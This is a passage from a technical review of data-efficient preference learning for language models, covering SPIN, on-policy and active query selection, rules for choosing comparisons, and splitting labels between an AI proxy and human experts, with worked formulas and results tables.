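Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method from early 2024, needs neither a judge nor expert queries. For each seed prompt, it treats the human answer as preferred and the policy's own answer as rejected. The original work used 50,000 seed examples. Chen and colleagues tested three arms with their 3,000 seed examples, using only the seed prompts. The first arm was standard SPIN. In the second, a hybrid, an evaluator picked the policy's worst answer as the rejected one. In the third, the evaluator chose both the preferred and the rejected answer from the policy's own. The evaluator had trained on seed answers.

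| Test | SPIN | Human answer over policy's worst | Policy's best over policy's worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU 0-shot | −0.61 | −0.58 | +0.06 |
| MMLU 5-shot | −1.72 | −1.85 | −0.13 |
| BBH with reasoning | −1.39 | −1.38 | +0.29 |
| BBH without reasoning | −14.9 | −17.69 | −1.58 |

Both arms that used human answers made the policy worse on every test. Chen and colleagues report an average gap of more than 6 points between these arms and the third, but the averages from their table are 4.3 and 5.0. Most of the gap comes from BBH without reasoning. On the other three tests, it averages 1.3 points.

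They attribute the result to overfitting on a small seed set. A related explanation is that human answers differ from a model's in many ways besides quality, such as length and phrasing, and DPO can exaggerate those differences too. Most of them disappear when both answers come from the policy. On this evidence, SPIN is a poor choice for a developer with only a few thousand examples, though the experiment doesn't count against SPIN at the scale it was designed for. The third arm hardly improved the policy either, so the gains of about a point in the main experiment depended on having many prompts beyond the seed data.

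### Keeping queries close to a changing policy

In this recipe, the evaluator trains on and scores answers from the same starting policy. This match lasts only one round because DPO changes how the policy writes, so a second round would need fresh expert scores on the new answers. Chen and colleagues stopped after one round to keep the effects of on-policy queries and active selection easy to measure.

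Research on simulated robots had already shown that queries about outdated behaviour can slow learning. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a square and reach a goal. A standard method chose clips for labelling either at random from all the agent's past behaviour or by how much several reward models disagreed about them. Both rules often picked clips of places the current policy no longer visited. Labels on these clips could improve the reward model overall without helping the agent with its next step. The agent learned faster when the queries came only from its recent behaviour.

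The same approach did better than two established methods on six locomotion tasks and three manipulation tasks, with the same number of queries. Hu and colleagues picked clips at random from roughly the last ten attempts, while the other two methods selected clips by disagreement from a longer history. When 20% or 50% of the queries came from the agent's whole history instead, performance on the locomotion tasks fell. The full method also changed how the agent replayed past experience, which contributed to the gains. The expert was a program that read the true reward, so the labels contained no human error.

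Queries can stay close to the current policy and still cover new behaviour. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a reward model trained on a fixed set of behaviour makes errors on unfamiliar behaviour, and that errors just beyond the current policy do the most damage because the policy will move there next. Their method makes the agent explore the area just beyond its current policy and includes both familiar and unfamiliar behaviour in the queries. In continuous control tasks, it used preference labels more efficiently than the baselines. An earlier workshop paper, *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also reports that more diverse feedback improved the efficiency of human labels. These findings are compatible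 with the results of Hu and colleagues, whose wasted queries were about regions the agent no longer visited.

Control tasks may exaggerate how much fresh queries help language models, because a robot's behaviour can change completely during training, whereas DPO keeps a language model fairly close to where it started. The best evidence from language models is *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Its offline arm collected all the expert choices on the starting model's answers, much as Chen and colleagues had done, then trained a reward model and, after that, the policy. Its online arms updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices, so each query used the current policy's answers.

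The best online arm needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline arm with 200,000. It also picked the pair of answers on which the reward model was most uncertain, so fresh queries don't account for the whole gain. But an online arm that chose pairs at random also did much better than the offline arm, as did a simpler version that retrained both models from scratch after every 25,600 choices and comes closest to repeating the 2024 recipe.

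The expert in these experiments was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Its choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, which the trained reward models also assume, and it also graded the final policies. Human choices would fit the Bradley-Terry model less well, so the reduction in queries could be smaller with human experts. Asghari and colleagues also found that the advantage grew with the number of choices, so with 1,700 choices, refreshing the queries may bring only a modest gain.

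Even if the evaluator's examples come from the policy, the policy's own training pairs could come from another model. In *CroCo* (2026), DPO on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model improved EuroLLM-9B by at most 1.7 points, and often not at all, while training on EuroLLM-9B's own answers worked in 10 of 14 settings. But in *InCo-DPO* (2025), Mistral-Base, a model with little fine-tuning, learned more from the answers of the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than from its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been extensively fine-tuned, did better with on-policy answers.

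Llama-2 trained on 3,000 seed examples is more like Mistral-Base than like these two models, so a stronger model's answers might have improved it more than its own did. Most developers now start from a well-tuned model, and on-policy pairs look like the right choice for such a model.

No published work seems to replicate the whole recipe on a newer model. The nearest test of its selection step is *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which used Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma models of up to 7 billion parameters. Choosing on-policy pairs by an uncertainty rule gave little or no benefit over choosing them at random. But the labels trained the policy directly, without a proxy, and the study did not test k-centre selection or any other diversity-based rule.

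## Choosing which comparisons the expert should judge

K-centre selection picks single answers for the expert to score, based only on how spread out they are. Comparisons offer more choice, since ten answers to one prompt make 45 pairs. Some of those pairs would be far more informative for a reward model than others, and the Bradley-Terry model can be used to calculate how informative each would be.

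### Information in one comparison

Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$. In a neural network, the features can be the inputs to the final layer. Let $z$ be the first answer's features minus the second's. The predicted chance that the expert prefers the first answer is then $p = \sigma(\theta^\top z)$.

Let $l$ be 1 if the expert chooses the first answer and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the label's log-likelihood with respect to the weights is $(l-p)\,z$. Multiplying this by its own transpose and averaging over the two possible labels gives the Fisher information of the comparison:

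$$\mathcal{I} = p(1-p)\, z z^\top$$

Information from separate comparisons adds up. The inverse of the total approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, so more information means smaller errors.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the expert is equally likely to choose either answer, 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9, and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. For the same difference in features, nearly three comparisons at 90% give about as much information as one at 50%. But the difference in features matters too. The expert is about equally likely to choose either of two paraphrases of the same advice, but the choice reveals almost nothing because their features are almost the same.

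In the example below, completeness has a weight of 2 and plain language a weight of 1. Total information is $p(1-p)$ times the squared length of $z$.

| Pair | Difference in completeness and plainness | Score gap | $p$ | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-paraphrases | 0.1, −0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.013 |
| Fuller but less plain | 1, −2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Fuller, equally plain | 1, 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
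| Fuller and plainer | 1, 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.088 |

The "fuller but less plain" pair is the most informative, but the developer can't rely on such pairs alone because they only show how the expert trades completeness against plainness. Weights of 2 and 1 and weights of −2 and −1 both predict an even split on these pairs, but the negative weights would get every other preference backwards.

The determinant of the total information matrix measures how well the labels determine the weights jointly. It is zero after two "fuller but less plain" comparisons. Replacing one of them with "fuller and plainer" raises it to 0.071, and with "fuller, equally plain" to 0.105. The best second query is therefore the "fuller, equally plain" pair, which has a moderate gap.

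The closest pairs are not always the most informative, so the common advice to query them is too simple. A wide gap in score lowers $p(1-p)$, but it often comes with a large difference in features, which makes the pair more informative. With only one feature, in which the answers can differ by any amount, the most informative pair has a $p$ of about 0.92.

### Estimating uncertainty with an ensemble

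The $p$ in these formulas is an estimate, and it may be a bad one early in training. A common way to measure its reliability is to train an ensemble of small networks, called heads, on top of a large frozen model. The large model converts each answer into a list of numbers once. Each head starts from different random weights and learns to turn those numbers into a score. The heads tend to agree where the labels determine the score and to disagree elsewhere. The mean of the heads' outputs serves as the score, and their standard deviation serves as the uncertainty.

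Melikidze and colleagues used 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units, and retrained them after every 64 prompts. They added two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss. One keeps scores centred near zero, so that a constant difference between heads' scores doesn't count as disagreement. The other, which fades during training, keeps each head near its own random starting point so that the heads don't all converge on the same solution.

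Suppose the heads give answer A a score of 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and answer B a score of 0.4 with an uncertainty of 1.0. The mean scores imply a 65% chance that the expert prefers A. Taking A at its upper bound and B at its lower bound gives 89%, and the reverse gives 29%. More labels could narrow that range. But if physicians are evenly split on a pair, $p$ will stay near 0.5 however many labels the developer collects. A rule that uses only the mean cannot distinguish uncertainty caused by too few labels from real disagreement among experts.

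The choice of frozen model matters a great deal. Melikidze and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model already trained on millions of preference pairs, so its features probably separated good general answers from bad ones before the first query. A developer in a specialist field may have no such model.

### Rules for choosing pairs

| Rule | Pair it picks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
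| Greatest uncertainty | Predicted preference closest to 50% | Near-duplicates |
| Largest gap | Highest and lowest predicted scores | Predictable labels |
| D-optimal design | Pairs that most increase the determinant of the information | Depends on good features |
| InfoMax | Widest range between lower and upper probabilities | Favours erratic answers |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that could each be the best | Often two good answers that barely differ |
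| Swiss tournament | Answers with similar scores so far | No scores for new answers |

D-optimal design comes from classical statistics. Finding the best 500 pairs among 20,000 exactly is impractical, so Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, start with the whole pool and calculate how much the determinant depends on each pair. This amounts to ranking pairs by

$$p(1-p)\; z^\top M^{-1} z$$

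where $M$ is the information in the whole pool. The second factor is large when few other pairs differ in the same way. A "past-aware" version of the rule also counts the information in earlier labels, so a pair that resembles old ones is worth less.

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing comparisons, including random choice, on Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless conversations. Three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters generated ten answers to each training prompt. In each round, a rule selected 125 to 1,000 pairs of answers from a pool of 20,000, and a public reward model stood in for the expert to label the better answer in each pair. The judge was a small network on frozen features. The two D-optimal rules generally produced the most accurate judges for a given number of labels, with less variation between runs than the other rules. They did better with smaller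 batches, perhaps because ranking pairs separately can put several similar pairs in the same batch.

The same study found that comparing answers to different prompts made labels more useful under every rule. This may not hold for people. A reward model can compare headache advice with tax advice because it scores both, but a physician might find the comparison meaningless.

Thompson sampling draws a random score for each answer from between its lower and upper bounds and picks the answer with the highest score. A second draw picks the opponent. An answer with a modest average but high uncertainty is therefore sometimes chosen. The method was designed for problems where every poor choice does harm, such as showing a customer a bad recommendation. A bad answer does no extra harm in a preference dataset, so avoiding bad answers has no value in itself.

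Each round of a Swiss chess tournament pairs players with similar results so far. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, replaced this rule with one that pairs items by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that one item beats the other. They simulated 100 items with hidden quality values and measured how well each method recovered those values. Random pairs with a Bradley-Terry fit needed over 17,500 comparisons to beat their method. They report that their own method used around 550 comparisons in one experiment and up to 2,500 in another, so it is unclear how many comparisons it saves.

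The simulation used no language model. A tournament ranks only the items in it. It could help an expert rank many answers to one important prompt, but a reward model would have to learn from the results before it could score a new answer.

### A guarantee on the number of labels

D-optimal design tries to estimate every weight accurately. If a developer only needs to know which answer in each pair is better, this can waste labels. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose a rule that picks the pair with the largest value of

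$$D(z) - |\hat\theta^\top z|$$

where $\hat\theta^\top z$ is the estimated score gap and $D(z)$ is its margin of error. Suppose three pairs have estimated gaps of 3 ± 2, 0.2 ± 0.8 and 0.05 ± 0.04. Choosing the widest margin would select the gap of 3, although the whole interval is above zero and the better answer is already clear. Choosing the smallest gap would select 0.05, which is also clear. Zhao and Jun's rule selects 0.2 ± 0.8, the only pair still in doubt.

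They also describe a more elaborate method with a guarantee that, with high probability, it ranks every pair in a fixed pool correctly. The number of labels it needs depends on

$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} z}{(\theta^\top z)^2}, \qquad H(\lambda) = \sum_z \lambda_z\, p_z(1-p_z)\, z z^\top$$

where $\lambda_z$ is the share of queries that goes to each pair. The numerator is the variance of a pair's estimated gap, multiplied by the number of labels, and the denominator is the true gap squared. So $\rho^*$ is roughly the number of labels at which the hardest pair's gap equals its typical error, if the developer divides the queries in the best possible way.

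Earlier guarantees for this kind of problem covered only the worst case, whereas this one gives a smaller number for easier pools. It is also close to the best possible in one respect if no preference is stronger than 90%, because $\rho^*$ is then at most 1.4 times the matching quantity in a lower bound that applies to every reliable method. If preferences reach 99%, the factor is about 13. These factors leave out constants, logarithms and the guarantee's other terms.

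The guarantee relies on strong assumptions. The score must be exactly linear in known features, the expert's choices must be independent and follow the assumed probability model, and no pair can be an exact tie. The developer must also know in advance how one-sided the preferences can be. The method ends by repeating every question from its main phase, because the proof needs labels that were not used to choose the questions. A physician who remembers a case will probably repeat the first answer, which would violate the independence assumption.

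The number of labels needed for the guarantee is also far too large to use. In one of Zhao and Jun's simulations, with 100 pairs and 15 features, their formula requires more than six million labels for the warm-up phase alone at 95% confidence, but they used 75.

The simpler rule is more practical. On human choices from the Anthropic data, it produced more accurate judges than five alternatives, including random choice and D-optimal design. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly. Choosing the smallest gap started slowly and nearly caught up. Judges trained with the simpler rule also tended to pick better answers from sets of eight, as scored by two public reward models. The advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

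One of their theoretical examples shows both the strength and the drawback of this goal. Each of 100 pairs tests a different feature, and the score gap is 1 in 99 of them and 0.1 in the last. Ignoring constants and logarithms, spreading queries evenly takes about 10,000 labels, while the new rule takes about 200. But half of those 200 go to the pair with the 0.1 gap, where the expert prefers the better answer only 52.5% of the time, and few uses of a judge would depend on getting that pair right.

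Judging steps in a mathematical argument is a better fit, because a single wrong step can invalidate everything after it. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) introduced ActPRM, a method for training a judge of individual reasoning steps. The judge assesses each solution and sends only the ones it is uncertain about to an expensive reasoning model for labelling. This matched or improved on training with every label while using half as many. The expert was a model here too, so the study doesn't show how much time the method would save a mathematician.

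### Thirty answers per prompt, two judged

Melikidze and colleagues, who call their method ActiveUltraFeedback, ran the broadest comparison of selection rules. They had 30 open models, from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answer each of about 60,000 prompts. A rule then chose two answers per prompt for labelling. The expert was Qwen 3 235B, which scored both answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. The answer with the higher average became the preferred one. On AlpacaEval 2, this expert agreed with people 62.7% of the time.

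Two new rules are designed to select pairs of answers that differ widely in quality. *Double reversed Thompson sampling* (DRTS) draws random scores for the answers and picks the highest-scoring one, then draws new scores and picks the lowest-scoring one. *DeltaUCB* picks the pair with the highest upper bound on the probability that one answer beats the other.

They trained a reward model on each resulting dataset and, separately, an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO. The table shows the gains in percentage points, on four benchmarks for the policy and on RewardBench 2 for the reward model. MaxMin has the expert judge all 30 answers and keeps the best and worst. The UltraFeedback rule takes the best of four random answers and one of the other three.

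| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Average gap, 5-point scale | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 4 | 0.94 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 3.32 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.51 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
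| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

MaxMinLCB is another rule for finding the best answer. It picks the answer with the strongest worst-case prediction against the others, then pairs it with the answer most likely to beat it.

For policies, the advantage of the two new rules looks real. Across five repeats with different random seeds, DRTS gained an average of 11.4 points and DeltaUCB 10.1, still more than double the gain from random pairs. The advantage also held on three other sets of prompts. Much of it came from AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA, and neither rule beat random pairs on instruction following in the repeats.

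The evidence is weaker for reward models. In the five repeats, DRTS gained 27.7 points and DeltaUCB 28.2, about the same as the single random run. The higher figures in the table may be partly due to tuning. Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 settings for each rule that used the ensemble and kept the ones that did best on the benchmarks, whereas random choice had none to tune. The repeats may have used different settings, so the comparison isn't exact. Across all four sets of prompts, the tuned rules beat random choice by an average of 2 to 4 points.

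The claim of equal results with one-sixth of the data applies to policies. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB trained a better policy than 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback rule, or by any of the three older uncertainty-based rules. For reward models, the saving was only about a third. At $10 per comparison, 50,000 fewer labels would save $500,000. Writing 30 answers to each of 10,000 prompts would take about 100 GPU-hours at the study's rate, which would cost far less than the labels saved. But the label savings don't account for the labels used to train the Skywork model on which the ensemble is built.

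### Close pairs or wide gaps

According to information theory, pairs with small or moderate gaps should be the most useful, but the best policies in this study came from pairs with very wide gaps. The main reason seems to be that training a judge and training a policy are different goals. InfoMax chose pairs with an average gap of only half a point. Its reward model was at least as good as the one trained on random pairs, but its policy barely improved. When both answers are excellent, DPO can push the policy away from one of them because of a trivial difference, but a judge needs examples of fine distinctions to learn to make them.

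But close pairs alone don't guarantee a good reward model. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB also chose close pairs, and their reward models were poor. The answers they compared averaged about 4.7 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for InfoMax, so their reward models were trained on few bad ones. A good reward model seems to need training examples from the whole range of quality.

Wide gaps can also mislead a judge if they always come from the same two models. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if preferred and rejected answers come independently from two separate sources, the Bradley-Terry model can fit the data exactly, with the score

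$$r(x,y) = \ln\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that each source would write the answer. A reward model trained only on a large model's answers over a small model's therefore learns to tell which of the two wrote an answer. This probably helps explain why such pairs trained good policies but a bad judge. DRTS and DeltaUCB avoid the problem by drawing on 30 models and checking each pair with the expert.

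Some kinds of label noise could also favour wide gaps, but random answers strengthen the case for close pairs when the goal is to fit scores. If the expert answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, an evenly matched pair loses 19% of its information. The loss rises to 39% for a pair where the expert would otherwise prefer one option 90% of the time, and to 86% where the expert would prefer it 99% of the time.

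Systematic bias has the opposite effect. If a judge adds half a point to the score of every longer answer, it reverses its preference only where the shorter answer was ahead by less than half a point. Wide gaps avoid these reversals. They also make it easier to learn which answer is better, though not by how much, because one label is right 90% of the time when $p$ is 0.9 but only 55% when $p$ is 0.55. Pukdee and colleagues likewise find that preferences are easier to learn when the margins are large and the comparisons connect the answers well. Melikidze and colleagues didn't vary the noise in their labels, so its contribution to their results is unknown.

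Any rule for choosing pairs with wide gaps is limited by the pool of answers. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted DRTS to the 15 largest models, the policy's gain fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. The gain was 7.3 points with the 15 smallest models and 9.0 with the five largest and five smallest. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit with a third as many answers, provided that some come from weak models. If all the answers come from one good policy, there may be few wide gaps. Shen and colleagues used a single model to generate their ten answers per prompt, which may be one reason why choosing the largest gap did worse than D-optimal design in their tests.

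These results suggest using the expert's time on varied pairs with small to moderate gaps to build the judge, then using the judge to find pairs with wide gaps to train the policy. When two answers differ by nearly three points out of five, the expert's verdict is usually predictable, so a decent proxy could often supply the label.

### When random choice does as well

The benefit of wide gaps also depends on the training algorithm. With IPO, random pairs improved the policy by 12.3 points, against 12.6 for DeltaUCB and 15.8 for DRTS. With SimPO, the gains were 16.6, 17.5 and 18.1 respectively. Runs with different seeds varied by more than a point, so only DRTS with IPO was clearly ahead. However, random pairs needed the full dataset to achieve these gains, while DeltaUCB and DRTS got close to their best results with far fewer labels.

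Oh and colleagues likewise found that selection rules did little or no better than random choice, and Asghari and colleagues found that fresh queries helped a great deal even when pairs were chosen at random. For a developer with limited engineering time, fresh answers of varied quality will probably help more than a clever selection rule.

A selection rule also needs some labels before it works. The ensemble's heads start with random weights, so their early disagreements are a poor guide to what the expert's labels would add. A developer who can afford 1,500 physician comparisons could use the first few hundred on random pairs, then try D-optimal design or Zhao and Jun's simpler rule on the rest, since either takes little computing. The validation pairs should be random throughout, because pairs selected for being hard to judge would make the proxy look less accurate than it is on ordinary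 ones.

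## Dividing the labelling between proxy and expert

Once a proxy works, a developer can use it to label every pair before deciding which ones to pay the expert for. The selection rules in the previous section were meant to find the comparisons that would improve the proxy most. The task now is to finish labelling the policy's training data, using the expert only where the proxy is likely to be wrong.

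### Keep, drop or send

For each pair, the developer can keep the proxy's label, drop the pair, or send it to the expert. This choice usually depends on the proxy's confidence, which for a reward model is the Bradley-Terry probability of the answer it scores higher.

Suppose a proxy has judged 10,000 pairs and its confidence is well calibrated, so labels with 88% confidence are right about 88% of the time. The numbers below are assumptions.

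| Proxy's confidence | Pairs | Error rate | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 4,000 | 4% | 160 |
| 80 to 95% | 3,000 | 12% | 360 |
| 65 to 80% | 2,000 | 28% | 560 |
| Below 65% | 1,000 | 42% | 420 |

At $10 per expert comparison, correcting a wrong proxy label costs about $24 in the lowest group and $250 in the highest, because the expert agrees with most of the proxy's labels in the highest group.

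Dropping a pair costs nothing, but it makes the dataset smaller. If errors are random and the pairs evenly matched, $N$ labels with an error rate of $e$ carry about as much information as

$$N(1-2e)^2$$

correct ones. Each wrong label cancels a right one, which leaves a signal of $(1-2e)N$, while the random variation is still that of $N$ labels. The table applies this to several plans.

| Plan | Expert queries | Labels | Error rate | Equivalent correct labels |
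|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 10,000 | 15% | 4,900 |
| Drop below 65% | 0 | 9,000 | 12% | 5,200 |
| Drop below 80% | 0 | 7,000 | 7.4% | 5,100 |
| Send 1,000 random pairs | 1,000 | 10,000 | 13.5% | 5,300 |
| Send below 65% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10.8% | 6,100 |
| Send below 65%, drop 65 to 80% | 1,000 | 8,000 | 6.5% | 6,100 |
| Send below 80% | 3,000 | 10,000 | 5.2% | 8,000 |

Dropping the least confident pairs improves the dataset without any expert queries, but dropping the next group too loses slightly more than it gains. Sending a thousand random pairs to the expert does little better than dropping the thousand least confident pairs.

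Dropping is more attractive when new pairs are easy to generate. If the proxy judged another 10,000 pairs and the developer dropped those it was least confident about, the 5,200 would double without any expert queries. However, a larger dataset averages out only random errors. The main reason to query the expert is therefore to correct errors that the proxy makes consistently, and a confidence threshold may not find those.

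The formula also treats every corrected label as equally useful. But low-confidence pairs often contain two answers of similar quality, and in experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, DPO policies learned little from such pairs. This is another reason to drop some low-confidence pairs.

Expert queries help most when the proxy is uncertain because it has seen few similar examples, rather than because experts disagree. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a proxy that reads both answers together and outputs a preference and a separate measure of how far the pair lies from its training data. They sent pairs above a threshold distance to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that acted as the expert. On RewardBench, the proxy alone was right 87.3% of the time. Sending 9% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 89.2%, compared with 87.5%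 when the same number of pairs were chosen at random. Sending every pair gave 92.3%.

The benefit to a policy was smaller. When the small model supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning, the policy won 28.1% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark. Sending 18% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when pairs were sent at random.

A developer can set thresholds by grouping the validation pairs by confidence and counting the errors in each group. With 200 validation pairs, the most confident group in the example would contain about 80 pairs and three errors. Three errors give only a crude estimate of the group's error rate, and nobody will check its labels again.

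### Self-training on confident labels

*Self-training* trains the next version of the proxy on the expert's labels and the current proxy's confident labels. This can help because the confident labels are mostly right and cover far more prompts and answers than the expert's. A proxy that has learned to prefer accurate answers may learn from the new pairs what other features accurate answers share.

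It also makes confident errors worse. Suppose the proxy prefers, with 85% confidence, an answer that recommends a drug unsafe in pregnancy. The label passes an 80% threshold, and training on it raises the proxy's confidence further. Confidence on similar pairs at 75% may also rise and pass the threshold in the next round. An expert's label would have produced a large correction, but the expert never sees the pair. By the third round, the training data may contain hundreds of wrong labels on the subject and only a handful from experts.

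He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, tested the method with a threshold of 80%. They trained two language models on part of a collection of eight public preference datasets, hid the remaining labels, and ran three rounds of self-training. They also tried PairRM, the ready-made comparison model, with no new labels. The scores are averages on RewardBench.

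| Model | Labelled pairs | Before self-training | After three rounds | With every true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43,750 | 68.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 175,000 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| PairRM | 0 | 58.0 | 70.1 | not tested |

Llama closed 88% of the gap to full labelling with a sixteenth of the labels. The better judge also produced a better policy, though still a poor one. Gemma 2B scored 2.29 out of 10 on MT-Bench after DPO on the self-trained judge's labels, compared with 1.76 using labels from the judge before self-training.

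PairRM's average does not reveal that its accuracy on Chat Hard, one of RewardBench's four categories, fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, which is worse than guessing. He and colleagues say that the Chat category favours longer answers and Chat Hard favours shorter ones. PairRM trained only on its own confident labels, so self-training may have strengthened an existing preference for length. They did not test this directly, and Llama's accuracy on Chat Hard rose.

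Conditions in this study were also favourable. Gemma began underconfident, so labels that passed an 80% confidence threshold were more reliable than their confidence suggested. With an overconfident proxy, the same threshold would let in more errors. At the physician's price, 43,750 comparisons would cost $437,500. He and colleagues acknowledge that with very few labels, the first model may be too weak to label well, and its errors could spread through later rounds.

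*PerSPL* (2026), a newer method that learns individual users' preferences, tries to limit the spread of errors. It calibrates its confidence only on labelled examples and restarts the reward model from random weights before each round, whereas He and colleagues continued training the same model. Restarting prevents an error from surviving in the model's weights, but the error can still return through the labels.

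### RLTHF: sending people the suspicious labels

*RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback; Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) is a Microsoft method that starts with labels from an AI judge. It then uses a reward model to find the mistakes by looking for labels that don't fit the rest of the dataset.

1. An AI judge, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, labels every pair from a description of the task and some criteria.
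2. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trains on those labels.
3. For each pair, the developer subtracts the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the preferred one, then ranks the pairs by this gap. A large positive gap means that the reward model agrees strongly with the label it trained on, and a negative gap means that it disagrees.
4. Plotted in order, the gaps fall steeply at first, flatten out, then plunge. The developer marks the two bends. Labels before the first bend, called the *elbow*, are mostly right, and labels after the second, called the *knee*, are the least reliable.
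5. The developer flips the labels with the strongest disagreement, without asking anyone. The cutoff is the elbow's gap with its sign reversed. If the elbow is at +3, for example, every label with a gap below −3 flips.
6. People judge the next group, starting from that cutoff.
7. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the more trustworthy AI labels. It leaves out those near the knee, though fewer of them in later rounds.
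8. The cycle repeats from step 3 with the new reward model.

The method works because a reward model learns a pattern that runs through thousands of labels more easily than it memorises exceptions. If GPT-4o usually picks the accurate summary but picks the wrong one in a few hundred pairs, the reward model learns the usual preference, and its predictions disagree with GPT-4o's labels on those pairs.

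Xu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF (Anthropic's 161,000 pairs of helpful and harmless conversations) and TL;DR (93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts). They ran the cycle on a random quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the full dataset. Accuracy on unseen HH-RLHF pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, and on TL;DR from 78.8% to 88.0%.

They then used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set of labels. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each trained model's answers with those of the same model before DPO.

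| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs judged by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF reportedly reaches the quality of full human annotation with 6% of the human labels on HH-RLHF and 7% on TL;DR. Its lead over full human annotation is about the size of the sampling error on 4,000 test prompts, so it is safer to call the two equal.

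Those percentages are shares of the full dataset. They come to about 9,700 and 6,500 comparisons, which would cost $97,000 and $65,000 at the physician's price. Within the quarter of the dataset where people worked, they judged about one pair in four. The counts exclude the test labels that Xu and colleagues used to compare sample sizes before settling on a quarter. For a developer who wants only 20,000 pairs in total, 6%, or 1,200 labels, may not be enough.

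A larger caveat is that the "human" labels were edited using a reward model. Xu and colleagues answered queries with labels from the datasets and collected no new human judgments. They first trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They used these edited labels as the reference in every experiment, including the all-human arm.

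RLTHF argues that the original labels contain many mistakes, and on HH-RLHF, policies trained on the edited labels did better, with a win rate of 55.7% compared with 51.0% for the original labels. But the editing removes the choices that a reward model predicts poorly, some of which were mistakes and others probably real differences in what people value. Because RLTHF uses a reward model to find errors, it should do better on labels that another reward model has already edited than on answers from real physicians, which would be less consistent.

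It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing the right pairs. In a separate test that began with GPT-4o mini's labels, Xu and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured accuracy after five rounds.

| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, without repeating them or leaving out doubtful AI labels | 75.8% | 76.0% |
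| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Targeted human labels had almost no effect until each was counted four times and the doubtful AI labels were removed. The random arm in the main experiment seems to have had neither change, so random selection might have done better with the same treatment. A few hundred expert labels mixed into thousands of proxy labels will therefore have little effect unless the developer gives them extra weight.

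The version without human labels is a form of self-training, which worked for He and colleagues but failed here, probably because the starting labels were worse. He and colleagues began with the datasets' true labels, whereas a quarter of the labels here were wrong, presumably often in consistent ways. Self-training can build on good labels, but it has no new information with which to correct wrong ones.

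### Learning which prompts need people

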